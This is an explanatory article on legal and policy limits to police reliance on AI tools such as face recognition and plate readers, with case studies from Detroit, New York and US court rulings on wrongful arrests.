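# Limits on AI in police decisions: advisory outputs, officer accountability and bans on automated arrest and force

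## Police powers, AI outputs and the three kinds of limit

Limits on AI in police decisions are rules about how far officers may rely on software when they stop, search, arrest or detain people, or use force against them. The software finds faces that resemble a suspect's, scores people for risk, raises alarms about guns or wanted cars, and drafts reports. It is already common. The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) draws on a meeting of 13 American agencies, mostly from the West Coast. Of these, 83 per cent had formally deployed at least one AI tool, and 44 per cent had given no staff any AI training. The sample was small and invited, so the figures are only a rough guide.

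Nearly all the rules let a machine inform a decision but require a person to make it. They differ in how much checking that person must do and in who can act when the checking fails.

### What an officer needs before acting

In the United States, the more an officer intrudes on someone, the stronger the legal grounds must be. A stop, which is a brief detention in the street or at the roadside, requires reasonable suspicion. The officer must be able to state specific facts, not just a hunch, suggesting that the person is involved in a crime. An officer who sees a man try the door handles of six parked cars at three in the morning has reasonable suspicion and may stop him to ask questions. The Supreme Court allowed such stops in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). According to the National Constitution Center's summary of the case, officers may also frisk a person they reasonably believe to be armed.

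An arrest or a search warrant needs probable cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Fourth Amendment Search Warrant Requirements* reports that the Supreme Court has described this as a "fair probability" on which reasonable and prudent people act, which is more than reasonable suspicion but not necessarily more likely than not. If the man by the cars is holding a laptop with someone else's name on it and the window next to him is broken, the officer now has probable cause to arrest him. The Court has refused to express the standard as a percentage, so no software score marks the point at which probable cause begins.

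An informant's tip is the closest thing in older case law to a machine's output. Justia's *Probable Cause* explains that in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court told magistrates to weigh the informant's reliability and basis of knowledge together with everything else in the affidavit, and to let strength in one make up for weakness in the other. An officer can likewise consider how often a program is right and what information its output is based on.

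In England and Wales, a constable may arrest on reasonable grounds for suspecting an offence, so a level of suspicion that supports only a brief stop in America can support an arrest. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 also requires reasonable grounds for believing that the arrest is necessary, as the College of Policing explains in *Response arrest and detention*. The same AI output can therefore bring an officer in England or Wales closer to making an arrest than it would an American officer.

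Detention here means keeping a person in custody after arrest, and the ground for it must continue for as long as the person is held. *PACE Code C 2023* (2023), the custody code for England and Wales, requires release "as soon as the need for detention no longer applies". In the United States, a judge must promptly confirm probable cause for anyone police arrest without a warrant and continue to hold. Force needs its own justification in both countries. It must be reasonable in the circumstances, and American officers may use deadly force only against a threat of death or serious injury.

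### Four kinds of output

An officer submits a still image, perhaps from a shop camera, and facial recognition software ranks the stored photographs that most resemble it. NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, describes the result as a list of possible matches for a person to review. Each photograph usually has a similarity score, which measures how alike the algorithm finds the two images, not the probability that they show the same person, let alone that the person is guilty.

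For example, suppose police search a database of one million photographs with software that, at its current setting, wrongly matches one stranger in 100,000. About ten strangers will match. If the offender's photograph is in the database and also matches, the list holds eleven faces, and with no other evidence each has about a one in eleven chance of being the right one. If the offender's photograph is not there, nobody on the list is the offender, but the list looks much the same. Even a correct identification shows only that the person was in the picture, perhaps as a customer. The College of Policing (2025), the professional body for police in England and Wales, calls the cut-off for a match a "configurable point" and expects forces to document their reasons for setting it where they do.

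**Risk-scoring software** groups people by recorded features and estimates how often people with similar records had some later outcome, such as a new arrest. If 30 in every 100 people in the top band had a new arrest, the score does not show which 30. Reasonable suspicion requires facts about what the person in front of the officer has done, and the score contains none. Its errors may also affect some groups more than others. *New standards body needed to stop 'AI wild west' in policing*, from the British law reform charity JUSTICE, cites an algorithm that was more likely to falsely label Black people as high risk and white people as low risk.

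An alarm from a gunshot detector, weapon-spotting camera or number-plate reader means that something resembled a pattern or an entry on a list. A plate alert, for example, means that the characters the camera read match a listed plate. The camera may have misread the plate, the list may be out of date, and the alert does not show who is driving. The Policing Project's *Police Disclosure of AI*, a model statute from a centre at New York University's law school, cites cases in which misread plates led officers to pursue and arrest the wrong person.

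*How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, outlines a procedure in which an AI system takes in information about an incident and drafts an account of what a particular officer did and saw, which that officer must review. The draft is plausible, but the program did not witness the incident, and such programs sometimes produce confident statements with no basis in fact. A wrong sentence in a report is harder to catch than a wrong face on a list of possible matches, because it reads as the officer's own testimony. Few departments can test these products themselves, since about three quarters of American agencies have fewer than 25 officers and so very few IT staff.

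### Advice, responsibility and prohibition

Most rules start by making the AI output advisory, so that it affects no one until a person decides to act. The Policing Project's *Principles for Sound Governance of High-Risk AI in Public Safety* says agencies should use AI to "guide agency decisions, but not allow those systems to make decisions for them". It also says staff should confirm outputs independently or investigate further "as appropriate", which leaves the amount of checking to the agency.

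The Policing Project's *Our Framework*, a model for state legislation, sets different checks for different tools. An officer would confirm the plate number before stopping a car on a plate reader's alert. A forensic examiner would review a face match independently to see whether they reach the same result. A fault in a gunshot detector may show up only as an odd jump in the totals, so somebody has to watch them. The model is unfinished because the Policing Project's *AI Governance Framework* (2025) is a preliminary draft that its drafters expect to revise substantially.

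The value of a human check depends on how the rule defines it. The College of Policing defines "human-in-the-loop" as "combining machine and human intelligence to inform decision making", and an officer who reads a name off a screen could satisfy that. The Toronto Police Services Board's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2022), a policy of the civilian body that governs the city's police, is stricter. It requires a qualified person who can "compare the input data with the output decision or classification" to confirm the result before anyone acts. The National Policing Institute calls human review "a design question, not a policy declaration", meaning that the agency has to decide where in the work the check happens, who is responsible for a wrong output and how staff record the review. One participant at its meeting described outputs that went through without scrutiny although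 nobody had chosen to stop reviewing them. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it, makes this likely.

Other rules determine who is accountable for a decision, covering both those who chose the AI tool and those who acted on its output. The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025) makes chief constables accountable for the technologies they buy and authorise, including their safety. British chiefs answer to elected police and crime commissioners until the government replaces those posts. Under the same guidance, officers keep their own duties under the law and the Code of Ethics, and are expected to judge when to depart from the AI's recommendations. Toronto's officers are accountable through the ordinary disciplinary process for every decision they make with AI's help. The Policing Project's *Police AI Policies*, a set of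 ten model provisions, would make officers who submit AI-drafted reports take responsibility for them by certifying that they have reviewed them for accuracy.

The strictest rules forbid a use outright. European data law, for example, generally forbids certain decisions made solely by machine. Toronto's board puts some tools in an "extreme risk" class that the police may not adopt. The class includes any application without a qualified human in the loop, any tool that predicts whether a person will offend, and any use in which the AI could slow an operator's reaction and so put lives at risk.

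The Policing Project takes a different view on the first of these. Its framework would let a system run without human review where review is neither practicable nor useful, provided that tests show exceptionally high performance. The argument for this exception is that a reviewer who is less accurate than the system adds errors. But an arrest requires facts about one person, which test results from thousands of uses don't provide, and nobody can cross-examine or discipline a program. The accuracy argument is therefore strongest for tasks like reading license plates and much weaker for arrests.

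### Three wordings and one arrest

Three phrases recur in these rules. They sound alike and differ a good deal in strictness.

The loosest limit is "a human decides". The College of Policing's *Data ethics principles* states, "The technology does not make the final decision." The College's *Deciding when to use AI* (2025) adds that the person deciding should be aware of the AI's risks and limitations. This wording specifies who decides but not what evidence the decision needs.

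A "not the sole basis" limit concerns the evidence. Under a 2023 California bill, a face match "shall not, under any circumstances, provide the sole basis for probable cause" (LegiScan, 2023). The officer needs other evidence as well, but the quoted sentence does not specify how strong it must be or where it must come from.

Read strictly, "lead only" is the strongest limit. Officers may investigate because of a match, but may not count it towards the grounds for arrest. The Policing Project's *Law Enforcement Use of Face Recognition Technology*, a checklist for state lawmakers, would bar results from being "considered positive identification or used to establish probable cause". Except in emergencies, police would also need a warrant or court order before arresting anyone they had identified this way. Many departments use the phrase more loosely. NACDL reports that most agencies say matches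 are only leads, but rarely define how much further evidence they need or how independent it must be. In many cases the match was the only or the main identification evidence. The California bill used "investigative leads" and "sole basis" in neighbouring sentences, and a department that treats the two as synonyms has in effect adopted the weaker "sole basis" rule.

In an invented case, a shop camera films a man stealing phones from a display cabinet. The software returns a list, and an officer glances at the top photograph for a few seconds, thinks it looks right, and arrests the man in it that evening without investigating further. The table compares this arrest with two others backed by more evidence.

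| What the officer has | "A human decides" | "Not the sole basis" | "Lead only", read strictly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The match and a glance | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| The match, and a shop assistant who picks out the same photograph | Kept | Kept on paper | Disputed |
| The match, and the man's fingerprint inside the cabinet | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The glance by the officer in the first row was not independent evidence, though the officer might argue that it was a second piece of evidence. The software chose that face because it resembled the image, and the officer merely noticed the same resemblance. If the officer was not qualified to make the comparison, the glance would break some fuller versions of "a human decides", such as Toronto's. It would also fall short of AB 1814, a 2024 California bill that, according to the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, requires officers to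 examine results with care and consider that a match could be wrong.

The middle row causes the most trouble in practice. The Markup's *These Wrongly Arrested Black Men Say a California Bill Would Let Police* (2024) explains that police commonly choose a face from the list and show it to a witness. Mistaken eyewitnesses are a leading cause of wrongful convictions, and because the software has already found someone who looks like the offender, a witness may well pick that person even if they are innocent. The ACLU of Maryland made this objection when it urged the state police not to accept a photographic lineup as the independent evidence that Maryland's statute requires. A directive against relying on the match alone did not prevent the false arrest of Alonzo Sawyer near Baltimore.

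### Where the limits are written and who can enforce them

An arrest can break a police department's AI policy and still be constitutional, because the constitutional test is whether the officer had probable cause. If police arrest someone with neither a warrant nor probable cause, the arrest is invalid and the court excludes the resulting evidence, as FindLaw's *The Fourth Amendment and Probable Cause* explains, though there are exceptions. Exclusion helps a defendant on trial, but an innocent person released without charge has no evidence to exclude and has to sue for damages. The probable cause test applies in both proceedings.

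A legislature can choose who enforces a statute. The Franklin Observer's *After a Bad Start in Boston in 2013, Mass and Other States* counts 15 American states with some law on police face recognition at the start of 2025. The Policing Project checklist would let injured people sue for damages and let the state attorney general stop an agency from using the technology. It would also make a violation grounds for dismissal or demotion and keep the results of unauthorised searches out of court. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to AB 1814 treat a violation as false arrest, with damages of up to $25,000.

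A police department enforces its own AI policy. Under *Police AI Policies*, a Chief AI Officer audits the system logs each year and refers violations to internal affairs, which may lead to suspension or dismissal. People who believe an AI system has harmed them can complain to the same officer, but they usually cannot sue under the policy itself. Where a civilian board writes the policy, as in Toronto, enforcement at least begins outside the police.

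A court settlement binds the parties to it, and the person who sued can go back to the judge if the police break the terms. Detroit has worked under such a settlement since 2024, but it does not bind neighbouring police departments. Vendor terms are a contract between the company and the agency, and the arrested person is not a party to it. The company can cut off a customer who ignores its conditions, though it loses the income. The Policing Project's principles would have the contract let the agency penalise a vendor whose system proved unsafe or unreliable, but the arrested person would not be a party to that contract either.

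None of these people can enforce anything if they do not know that police used the software. Prosecutors tend to rely on the eyewitness in court, and The Markup points out that the face search that led to the eyewitness can therefore stay hidden from the defence. *Police AI Policies* proposes a report in the case file that names the AI system and its role in the investigation, to help the prosecutor meet the duty of disclosure to the accused. Toronto's board likewise requires officers to tell the prosecutor when AI may have influenced any decision that may lead to charges.

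## Detroit and New York: a face match as an investigative lead

Police in Detroit and New York may treat a face match only as an investigative lead. Both departments have nevertheless arrested innocent men after the software matched them and a witness identified them. Detroit changed its rules to prevent this after one of those men, Robert Williams, sued the city. New York's rules still do not prevent such arrests, and its police run nearly 3,000 times as many searches as Detroit's.

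### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 a thief stole several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still from the shop's security video to the Michigan State Police, who ran a face recognition search. The search returned a possible match to a photograph from Williams's expired driving licence, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case page from the ACLU, the civil liberties group whose lawyers later represented him. Williams had been nowhere near the shop.

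Detectives then built a photo lineup around the licence photograph. A lineup shows a witness the suspect's picture among pictures of people the police know to be innocent, called fillers. BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, reports that a loss-prevention contractor for Shinola picked Williams from six photographs. The contractor had not been at the shop on the day of the theft and knew the thief only from the security video, so he was comparing the photographs with the same poor footage that the software had used.

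A detective applied for an arrest warrant, and the ACLU says the application left out facts that would have warned the magistrate that neither the match nor the lineup was reliable. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours in an overcrowded, dirty cell. He told detectives repeatedly that he was not the man in the picture. His was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest resulting from a false face match.

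A rule requiring a human to decide would have changed nothing here. People chose to hold the lineup, picked the photograph, wrote the application and signed the warrant, and none of them knew anything about the thief beyond what the video showed.

### The 2019 policy and its three signatures

Detroit police bought face recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy. The Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the department, approved the first policy in 2019, after the search that produced Williams's name and before his arrest. Security Magazine's *Detroit Police Can Continue to Use Facial Recognition* reported that the policy allowed searches only on still images of people suspected of violent crimes or home invasion. The policy also banned using the software on live video, on mobile devices or at protests, and barred police from arresting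 anyone on a match alone. Officers who broke it could lose their jobs.

The policy required analysts to check each match and get a supervisor's approval. Under the current version, the examiner who found the lead, a second examiner and a supervisor in the Crime Intelligence Unit, which runs the searches, must all sign off before the lead reaches the detective. These signatures guard against careless comparisons but give much less protection to an innocent man who looks like the thief, because all three people judge the same two pictures and a close resemblance will tend to persuade each of them.

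The sole-basis rule also had a gap, since a detective could count a witness's pick of the matched face as further evidence. While this policy was in force, in February 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for carjacking. She also sued. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* reports that the department defended the software and blamed a detective's handling of the photo lineup. That August the police chief, James White, said there must be other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity to commit the crime" (Fortune, 2024).

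### Why a lineup built on a match adds little

Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, said in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that a witness will predictably pick the picture that looks most like the suspect, so police had "used a computer to create a rigged lineup". The arithmetic below uses illustrative numbers to show how much difference this makes.

Suppose that one thief in five has a photograph in the database, and that when he does, the software ranks him first half the time. If police always pursue the top face, 100 of every 1,000 leads will point to the thief and the other 900 to an innocent person who resembles him.

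Bayes' rule gives the effect of a new piece of evidence. The odds of guilt after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by this ratio:

chance of seeing the evidence if the suspect is guilty ÷ chance of seeing it if the suspect is innocent

Before the lineup, the odds that the suspect is guilty are 1 to 9. Suppose a witness picks the real thief 60 per cent of the time when he is in the lineup, and picks somebody 36 per cent of the time when he is not. If the innocent suspect looks no more like the thief than the five fillers do, the witness picks each of the six people 6 per cent of the time. A guilty suspect is then 10 times as likely to be picked as an innocent one, so a pick raises the odds of guilt to 10 to 9, or a 53 per cent chance.

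A face search, by contrast, picks the suspect out of a whole database because he resembles the thief, while the fillers match only a general description. A witness trying to match a memory to one of six faces will often choose him even if he is innocent. If witnesses pick an innocent suspect 40 per cent of the time, the ratio falls to 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5, and the chance of guilt rises only from 10 to 14 per cent.

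The Shinola contractor, who had seen the thief only in the footage, is an even worse case because the identification repeated the software's comparison by eye. The contractor would pick an innocent man the software had matched almost as often as a guilty one, perhaps 55 per cent of the time compared with 60.

| What police add to the match | Guilty suspects it points to, out of 100 | Innocent suspects it points to, out of 900 | Chance that a suspect it points to is guilty |
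|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| An eyewitness's pick, if the suspect looks no more like the thief than the fillers do | 60 | 54 | 53% |
| An eyewitness's pick, if the suspect is the software's look-alike | 60 | 360 | 14% |
| A pick by someone who saw only the footage | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| Phone data placing the suspect at the scene | 50 | 9 | 85% |

The last row assumes that phone data would place half of guilty suspects and one in a hundred innocent suspects at the scene. The phone data is strong evidence because a person's face has no effect on where their phone was. This is the reason to ask for independent evidence, meaning evidence that the machine output did not produce or influence.

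The result depends most on the 40 per cent figure, which would vary with the witness, the fillers and the quality of the image. If it were 20 per cent, the chance of guilt after a pick would rise to only 25 per cent. Better software would not make the lineup much more informative either. If nine leads in ten were right, a pick would raise the chance of guilt only from 90 to 93 per cent. Nearly all the evidence of guilt would still come from the match, which is not enough for an arrest under the rules.

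Another remedy would be to take the fillers from the software's list of candidates, so that everyone in the lineup resembled the thief about equally. Detroit rejected this in its lineup rules, reasoning that even someone who knew the suspect might struggle to tell such faces apart. The city instead requires other evidence before a lineup.

### The 2024 settlement

The Detroit City Council approved a $300,000 payment to Williams in May 2024, according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*. On 28 June a federal judge dismissed the case by agreement and kept the power to enforce the settlement for four years. The city admits no liability in the settlement. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) includes the settlement and the two police directives that the settlement requires the department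 to follow.

The face recognition directive forbids arresting someone, or requesting an arrest warrant, based on a match alone or a match combined with a lineup. Both steps require "additional independent reliable evidence", such as DNA, phone data or a timeline of the suspect's movements. The directive also lists eyewitness testimony as an example. This makes sense if, say, a neighbour saw the robbery and knew the robber by name, but supervisors have to distinguish that kind of testimony from a lineup pick that merely follows the software's match.

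The lineup directive addresses that problem earlier in the investigation. Before any photo lineup, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence gives an independent basis for believing the suspect committed the crime, and a match alone is not enough. Only someone who saw the offender in person counts as a witness. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photographs one at a time, and nobody may tell the witness that police used face recognition. The witness records how confident they are.

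The lineup also may not include the photograph that the software returned. That rule gives an innocent suspect little protection by itself, since another picture of the same look-alike will also look like the thief. Requiring evidence before the lineup protects the suspect much more.

Before an arrest, the detective also needs written permission from their own commanding officer and from the commanding officer of Investigative Operations. The three people who sign the lead judge whether two faces look alike, while the commanders review the rest of the evidence. The form lists a DNA hit, a fingerprint hit, phone records and witness statements as possible evidence.

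The settlement also requires police to attach the lead report to any request for a warrant against a person it names. The report warns that a result is always false if the offender has no photograph in the database. It must show the submitted image before and after any editing and list faults such as bad light or an awkward angle. Examiners must also record how many other pictures of the matched person the database holds. If it holds six photographs of a man and the search returned only one, that is a reason to doubt the match. According to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024), the prosecutor receives these reports whenever charges follow an investigation that used face recognition at any stage, and defence lawyers may then be able to obtain them.

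Under these rules, the examiner would have rejected the request for a face search in the watch theft, because shoplifting is neither a violent crime nor a home invasion. If the search had gone ahead, the contractor could not have viewed a lineup as a witness, because he never saw the thief in person. Without a lineup, the detective would have had only the match to show the two commanders, and the magistrate would have received a report listing the faults of the image.

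The first of those barriers was already in the written rules in 2019. The larger change is that the settlement lets a court enforce the rules. Until June 2028 the city may not weaken the protections it added after Williams sued, and it must send any proposed changes to the ACLU of Michigan. But a person Detroit police wrongly arrest next year will not be a party to the agreement and would have to bring a new lawsuit for damages. After 2028 the Board of Police Commissioners could relax the rules. Within the department, any violation is major misconduct, and the directive prescribes dismissal for it.

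Detroit also had to train its detectives in how the searches work, what makes an image unreliable, and why a match is not an identification. Investigators elsewhere need such training too. In November 2026, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a report by HMICFRS, the inspectorate for England and Wales, noted that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a match.

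The agreement gave the department 180 days to audit its old cases. Auditors had to review every search logged from February 2017, identify those that led to an arrest or a warrant by 10 August 2023, and record what independent evidence police had. If police had only a match, or only a match and a lineup, the department had to tell the prosecutor. Telling the prosecutor matters most for people who were convicted. People arrested on a match and a lineup often face heavy pressure to plead guilty, Mayor told Fortune, and a guilty plea means there is no trial where the error might be discovered. A police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that the department had finished the audit, but could not immediately supply a summary of the findings.

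### From 136 searches to nine

Detroit police have almost stopped using face recognition. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* lists 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Those nine searches involved three murders, three robberies and three aggravated assaults, according to the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025), which runs to 28 December. All nine images were of Black men. Only one search produced a lead, and the department counted no breaches of its policy.

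The police attribute the fall to the stricter rules, and the timing mostly fits that explanation. White announced his changes in August 2023, and the sharpest drop came between 2023 and 2024. Money does not explain the fall, because the department ran 100 searches in 2023 despite having spent nothing on face recognition since 2022, and it can still use the state police's system at no charge to its own budget.

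The rules may have reduced searches, more likely by making a match less useful than by limiting which cases qualify. The limit to violent crimes and home invasions dates from 2019, so it cannot explain a fall that began years later. Previously, a detective with a match could go straight to a lineup and then to a warrant. Now the detective has to find independent evidence first, and a detective who already has evidence against a particular person has less need of a face search to find a name.

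The proportion of searches that produced a lead has fallen as well. In 2020, 60 per cent of 115 requests produced a possible match, compared with one of nine in 2025. Nine is a small number, but at the 2020 rate, nine requests would produce one lead or none only about four times in a thousand. Either examiners now reject matches they would once have passed on, or detectives are saving the tool for harder cases with worse images. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

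Detroit has had too few searches and known wrongful arrests to show whether the rules prevented any, even though all three cases that became lawsuits began before the settlement. The department ran 351 searches in 2020, 2021 and 2023 combined, and one of them led to a publicly known wrongful arrest, Woodruff's. At that rate, the 37 searches of 2024 and 2025 would have produced about a tenth of a wrongful arrest even under the old rules. The known cases are also a minimum, because an innocent person without an alibi may never be able to prove the mistake. A better test would compare how many leads ended in arrest, and on what evidence, before and after the change, but the department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how often face recognition has led to an arrest or conviction.

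The evidence shows that Detroit mostly stopped using the tool, probably mainly because of the rules, but it does not show how well the rules work when police do use it. ACLU lawyer Ramis Wadood welcomed the drop but said the number of searches should be zero, because studies have repeatedly found the technology unreliable, especially for people with darker skin. That objection is weaker against the newest software, because the best algorithms show very small differences between groups in recent tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. However, the institute found that most algorithms misidentify darker-skinned people, women and older people more often.

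Detroit police still defend face recognition as one tool among several for identifying a suspect. The Michigan State Police argue that without it, examiners would have to compare images by hand, making investigations slower and more expensive and putting the public at greater risk. Victoria Camille, a member of the Board of Police Commissioners, wants to keep it as a "last resort". These positions can be reconciled, because a search that gives detectives a name in a murder case with no other leads may be worth having even if they must then build the whole case from other evidence. The single lead in 2025 might have come from such a case, but one lead is not enough to determine whether the tool is worth keeping.

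Other Michigan police forces can also send images to the state police for a search without Detroit's restrictions. Wadood says similar problems are appearing across the state.

### New York: the same rule on a larger scale

New York's police have used face recognition since 2011, and their written rule resembles Detroit's. Under the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), a policy revised in February, a match is a lead that does not by itself justify a stop, an arrest or a search warrant. A trained investigator compares the software's candidates with the submitted image, other investigators review the choice, and a supervisor gives final approval. The detective must then establish probable cause with "other corroborating evidence".

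The rules of use in New York's policy do not exclude a lineup from the evidence that can corroborate a face match. A detective there can therefore still show a witness the photograph the software matched and treat the witness's agreement as corroboration, which Detroit now forbids. The New York department says it has never arrested anyone solely on a face recognition result. Detroit could have said the same about its arrest of Robert Williams, because a contractor had picked out his photograph.

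In early 2025 New York detectives were looking for a man who had exposed himself to a woman in Manhattan. One detective sent surveillance video to the Facial Identification Section, the police department's main face recognition unit, which found no match. A few hours later the detective recorded a possible match. It had come from the Special Activities Unit of the Intelligence Division, according to *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter of complaint from the Legal Aid Society, the city's main provider of free criminal defence.

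The match was to Trevis Williams, whose surname is his only connection to the Detroit case. Police arrested him in April 2025 after what Legal Aid calls an unduly suggestive identification procedure, and held him for two days. He is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and he told CBS New York that the man they wanted was 5 feet 6. His lawyer told The Chief, a newspaper for city workers, that prosecutors continued the case even after the defence offered evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene (*NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*). The case was eventually dismissed.

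The first unit to search for the man found no match. The second gave the detective a suspect, and she used that result. Under a careful procedure, the first result would have counted against the second. Legal Aid could not tell whether the Intelligence Division had used different software, edited the image or searched photographs outside the police department's own collection. In a letter, it asked the city's inspector general for the police, who works within the Department of Investigation, to find out how the police department was following its rules.

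The inspector general reported on 17 November 2026 that the police had largely complied with the city's surveillance disclosure law, but that supervision was patchy. According to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*, about 33 per cent of the Intelligence Division's searches in 2024 and 2025 were marked as having no supervisory review. Some units authorised to run searches had also failed to document peer reviews, so investigators could not easily verify that these had happened.

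The 33 per cent is a share of searches, and a search that finds nobody gives a supervisor nothing to approve, so the proportion of leads that went to detectives without review could be lower. The inspector general also found the written requirement ambiguous, so some of these omissions may not have broken any clear rule. However, a tick in a box marked "reviewed" would not show that the supervisor had looked closely. The figure measures only whether people followed the procedure, and does not show how many wrong matches a fuller review would have caught. The inspector general recommended that supervisors approve potential matches consistently.

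The report also covered searches run outside the department. Between October 2023 and October 2025, the Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau sent 98 approved requests to Customs and Border Protection, the federal border agency, for searches of outside photographs. The records showed no refusals and little explanation for the approvals. The approvals had not followed the policy then in force, which required the consent of one of three senior officials. The 2026 version replaces "or" with "and", so its wording requires all three to consent.

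An officer could also avoid the rules by asking someone at another agency to run the search. In one case, a fire marshal ran a pro-Palestinian demonstrator's photograph for a police detective using Clearview AI, a company whose database is made up of pictures collected from the web. A judge found that the search clearly violated police policy. The inspector general now wants formal authorisation and auditable records for every search through an outside agency.

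Image editing raises a similar worry. The policy lets investigators crop and rotate images and adjust their brightness, but the software the department bought also includes a paintbrush tool. Officials acknowledged that some former investigators had edited images extensively, but said current staff do not. If an investigator paints in a missing eye or jawline, the software searches for someone who resembles the altered image, so any match depends partly on features the investigator added.

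The best argument for New York's system is that it has few known wrongful arrests for the number of searches it runs. The Facial Identification Section ran about 26,000 analyses in 2025, while Legal Aid knows of seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition over five years. If the section averaged even half as many searches a year over that period, there was about one known wrongful arrest per 9,000 searches. But Legal Aid sees only its own clients, and they can complain about a face search only if someone tells them it happened. The rate per search is also of little use to someone already arrested, who needs to know what share of arrests that began with a match were mistakes. Nobody has published that figure.

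The two cities' rules differ more in enforcement than in wording. In Detroit, Williams's lawyers can ask a judge to order compliance. In New York, the inspector general made 17 recommendations, and a police spokesperson told the newspaper The Chief that the department was reviewing the report. The department says it has already moved the Intelligence Division's searches into one centre and put requests into a central case system, which should make it easier to notice when two units give conflicting answers.

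In 2022 the police rejected recommendations to keep records of edited images and to audit their searches. The City Council has since required both, through Local Law 55 of 2025. The audits go to the Department of Investigation and the public, Biometric Update reported when the council passed the measures. They may reveal a breach sooner than Legal Aid's letter did, since the inspector general's report came out almost 15 months after that letter.

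## American courts and Maryland's statute: arrests that begin with a machine error

Outside Detroit, innocent Americans arrested because of a software error usually have no settlement to enforce. They can sue the officers for violating the Constitution, or rely on a state statute if there is one. Lawsuits are difficult because, by the time of the arrest, other people have usually acted on the machine's output, such as a witness who identified the suspect or a magistrate who signed the warrant. The court then judges what those people did, and may not consider the original error.

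### The plate nobody read

On the night of 30 March 2009, a plate reader on a San Francisco police car misread a 3 as a 7 on the plate of a burgundy Lexus. The misread number was on the wanted list and belonged to a grey GMC truck. The driver of the Lexus was Denise Green, a 47-year-old Black woman with no criminal record. The officers in the car could not make out the blurry photograph or see the plate. They already had a suspect in custody, so they radioed the alert to other officers.

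Sergeant Ja Han Kim saw the Lexus pass. He knew the wanted plate belonged to a grey truck, and he saw the first three characters matched. He followed Green and at one point stopped behind her at a red light with a clear view of her plate, but did not read all of it. After backup arrived, he pulled her over. At least four officers drew guns on her, and Kim made her kneel and handcuffed her. He then ran her full plate number and found that nobody had reported the car stolen. Green says the stop lasted up to 20 minutes, but the police say it was much shorter.

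Green sued, and the trial judge granted the police summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that a judge may give when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. The judge reasoned that Kim had reasonably assumed the officers with the plate reader had checked the plate. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision and left it to a jury to decide whether Kim had reasonable suspicion.

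Both sides accepted that an unconfirmed alert does not by itself give an officer reasonable suspicion. San Francisco trained its officers to look at the plate and confirm that the number is wanted before making a stop. The officers with the plate reader confirmed that the number was wanted, but nobody checked the plate itself. The case therefore depended on whether Kim could assume that somebody had done so.

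An officer may act on a colleague's information if it is reasonable to do so, but must ask questions if the colleague leaves out important details. The officers with the plate reader never said that they had seen the plate, and no department policy made them, rather than Kim, responsible for checking it. The Lexus was the wrong make, model and colour. The city argued that the mismatch pointed to a different crime, since thieves put stolen plates on other cars. The appeals judges called the trial judge's conclusion plausible, but before a trial they had to draw disputed inferences in Green's favour. Kim admitted that if he had read the full plate, he would have had no reasonable suspicion.

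The jury would also have to decide whether the stop had become an arrest, which requires probable cause, and whether the officers had used too much force against Green, who had obeyed every order. Officers who have only reasonable suspicion may not normally use guns and handcuffs without a specific sign of danger, such as information that the driver is armed.

The judges wrote that Kim could certainly have relied on the word of an officer in the first car who had looked at the plate and also misread it. Green would then have lost her claim that the stop was unjustified, though not her complaints about the guns and handcuffs. A careless check by one officer can therefore give the next officer more legal protection than no check.

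### A warrant between the match and the arrest

Kim had no warrant. Detectives who start from a face match usually have time to get one, and a warrant makes it much harder to sue them.

Porcha Woodruff sued over her 2023 arrest in Detroit. A man had told police that a woman he had just spent several hours with was involved in stealing his car at gunpoint. Police ran a facial recognition search on an image of the woman from petrol station video, in which a hat hid her forehead and eyebrows. The software returned 73 candidates, and an examiner narrowed them down to Woodruff. A second analyst and a manager approved his choice, but the court record contains no evidence of how he made it. The next day the victim picked Woodruff from a photo lineup, and a magistrate later signed an arrest warrant.

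The detective, LaShauntia Oliver, realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant and had a large rose tattoo on her arm. By her own account, Oliver told a superior, tried to reach the prosecutor and told the magistrate at the first hearing that police had the wrong person. The magistrate replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant, so Oliver could not withdraw it herself. Police released Woodruff that evening, and a hospital treated her for contractions. The charges against her remained for another 19 days.

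In *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025), Judge Judith Levy of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called the arrest troubling but ruled for Oliver without a trial. A warrant approved by a magistrate is normally a complete defence to a false arrest claim. To overcome it, Woodruff had to show that Oliver had made a false statement or left out a fact, deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that a truthful account would not have established probable cause.

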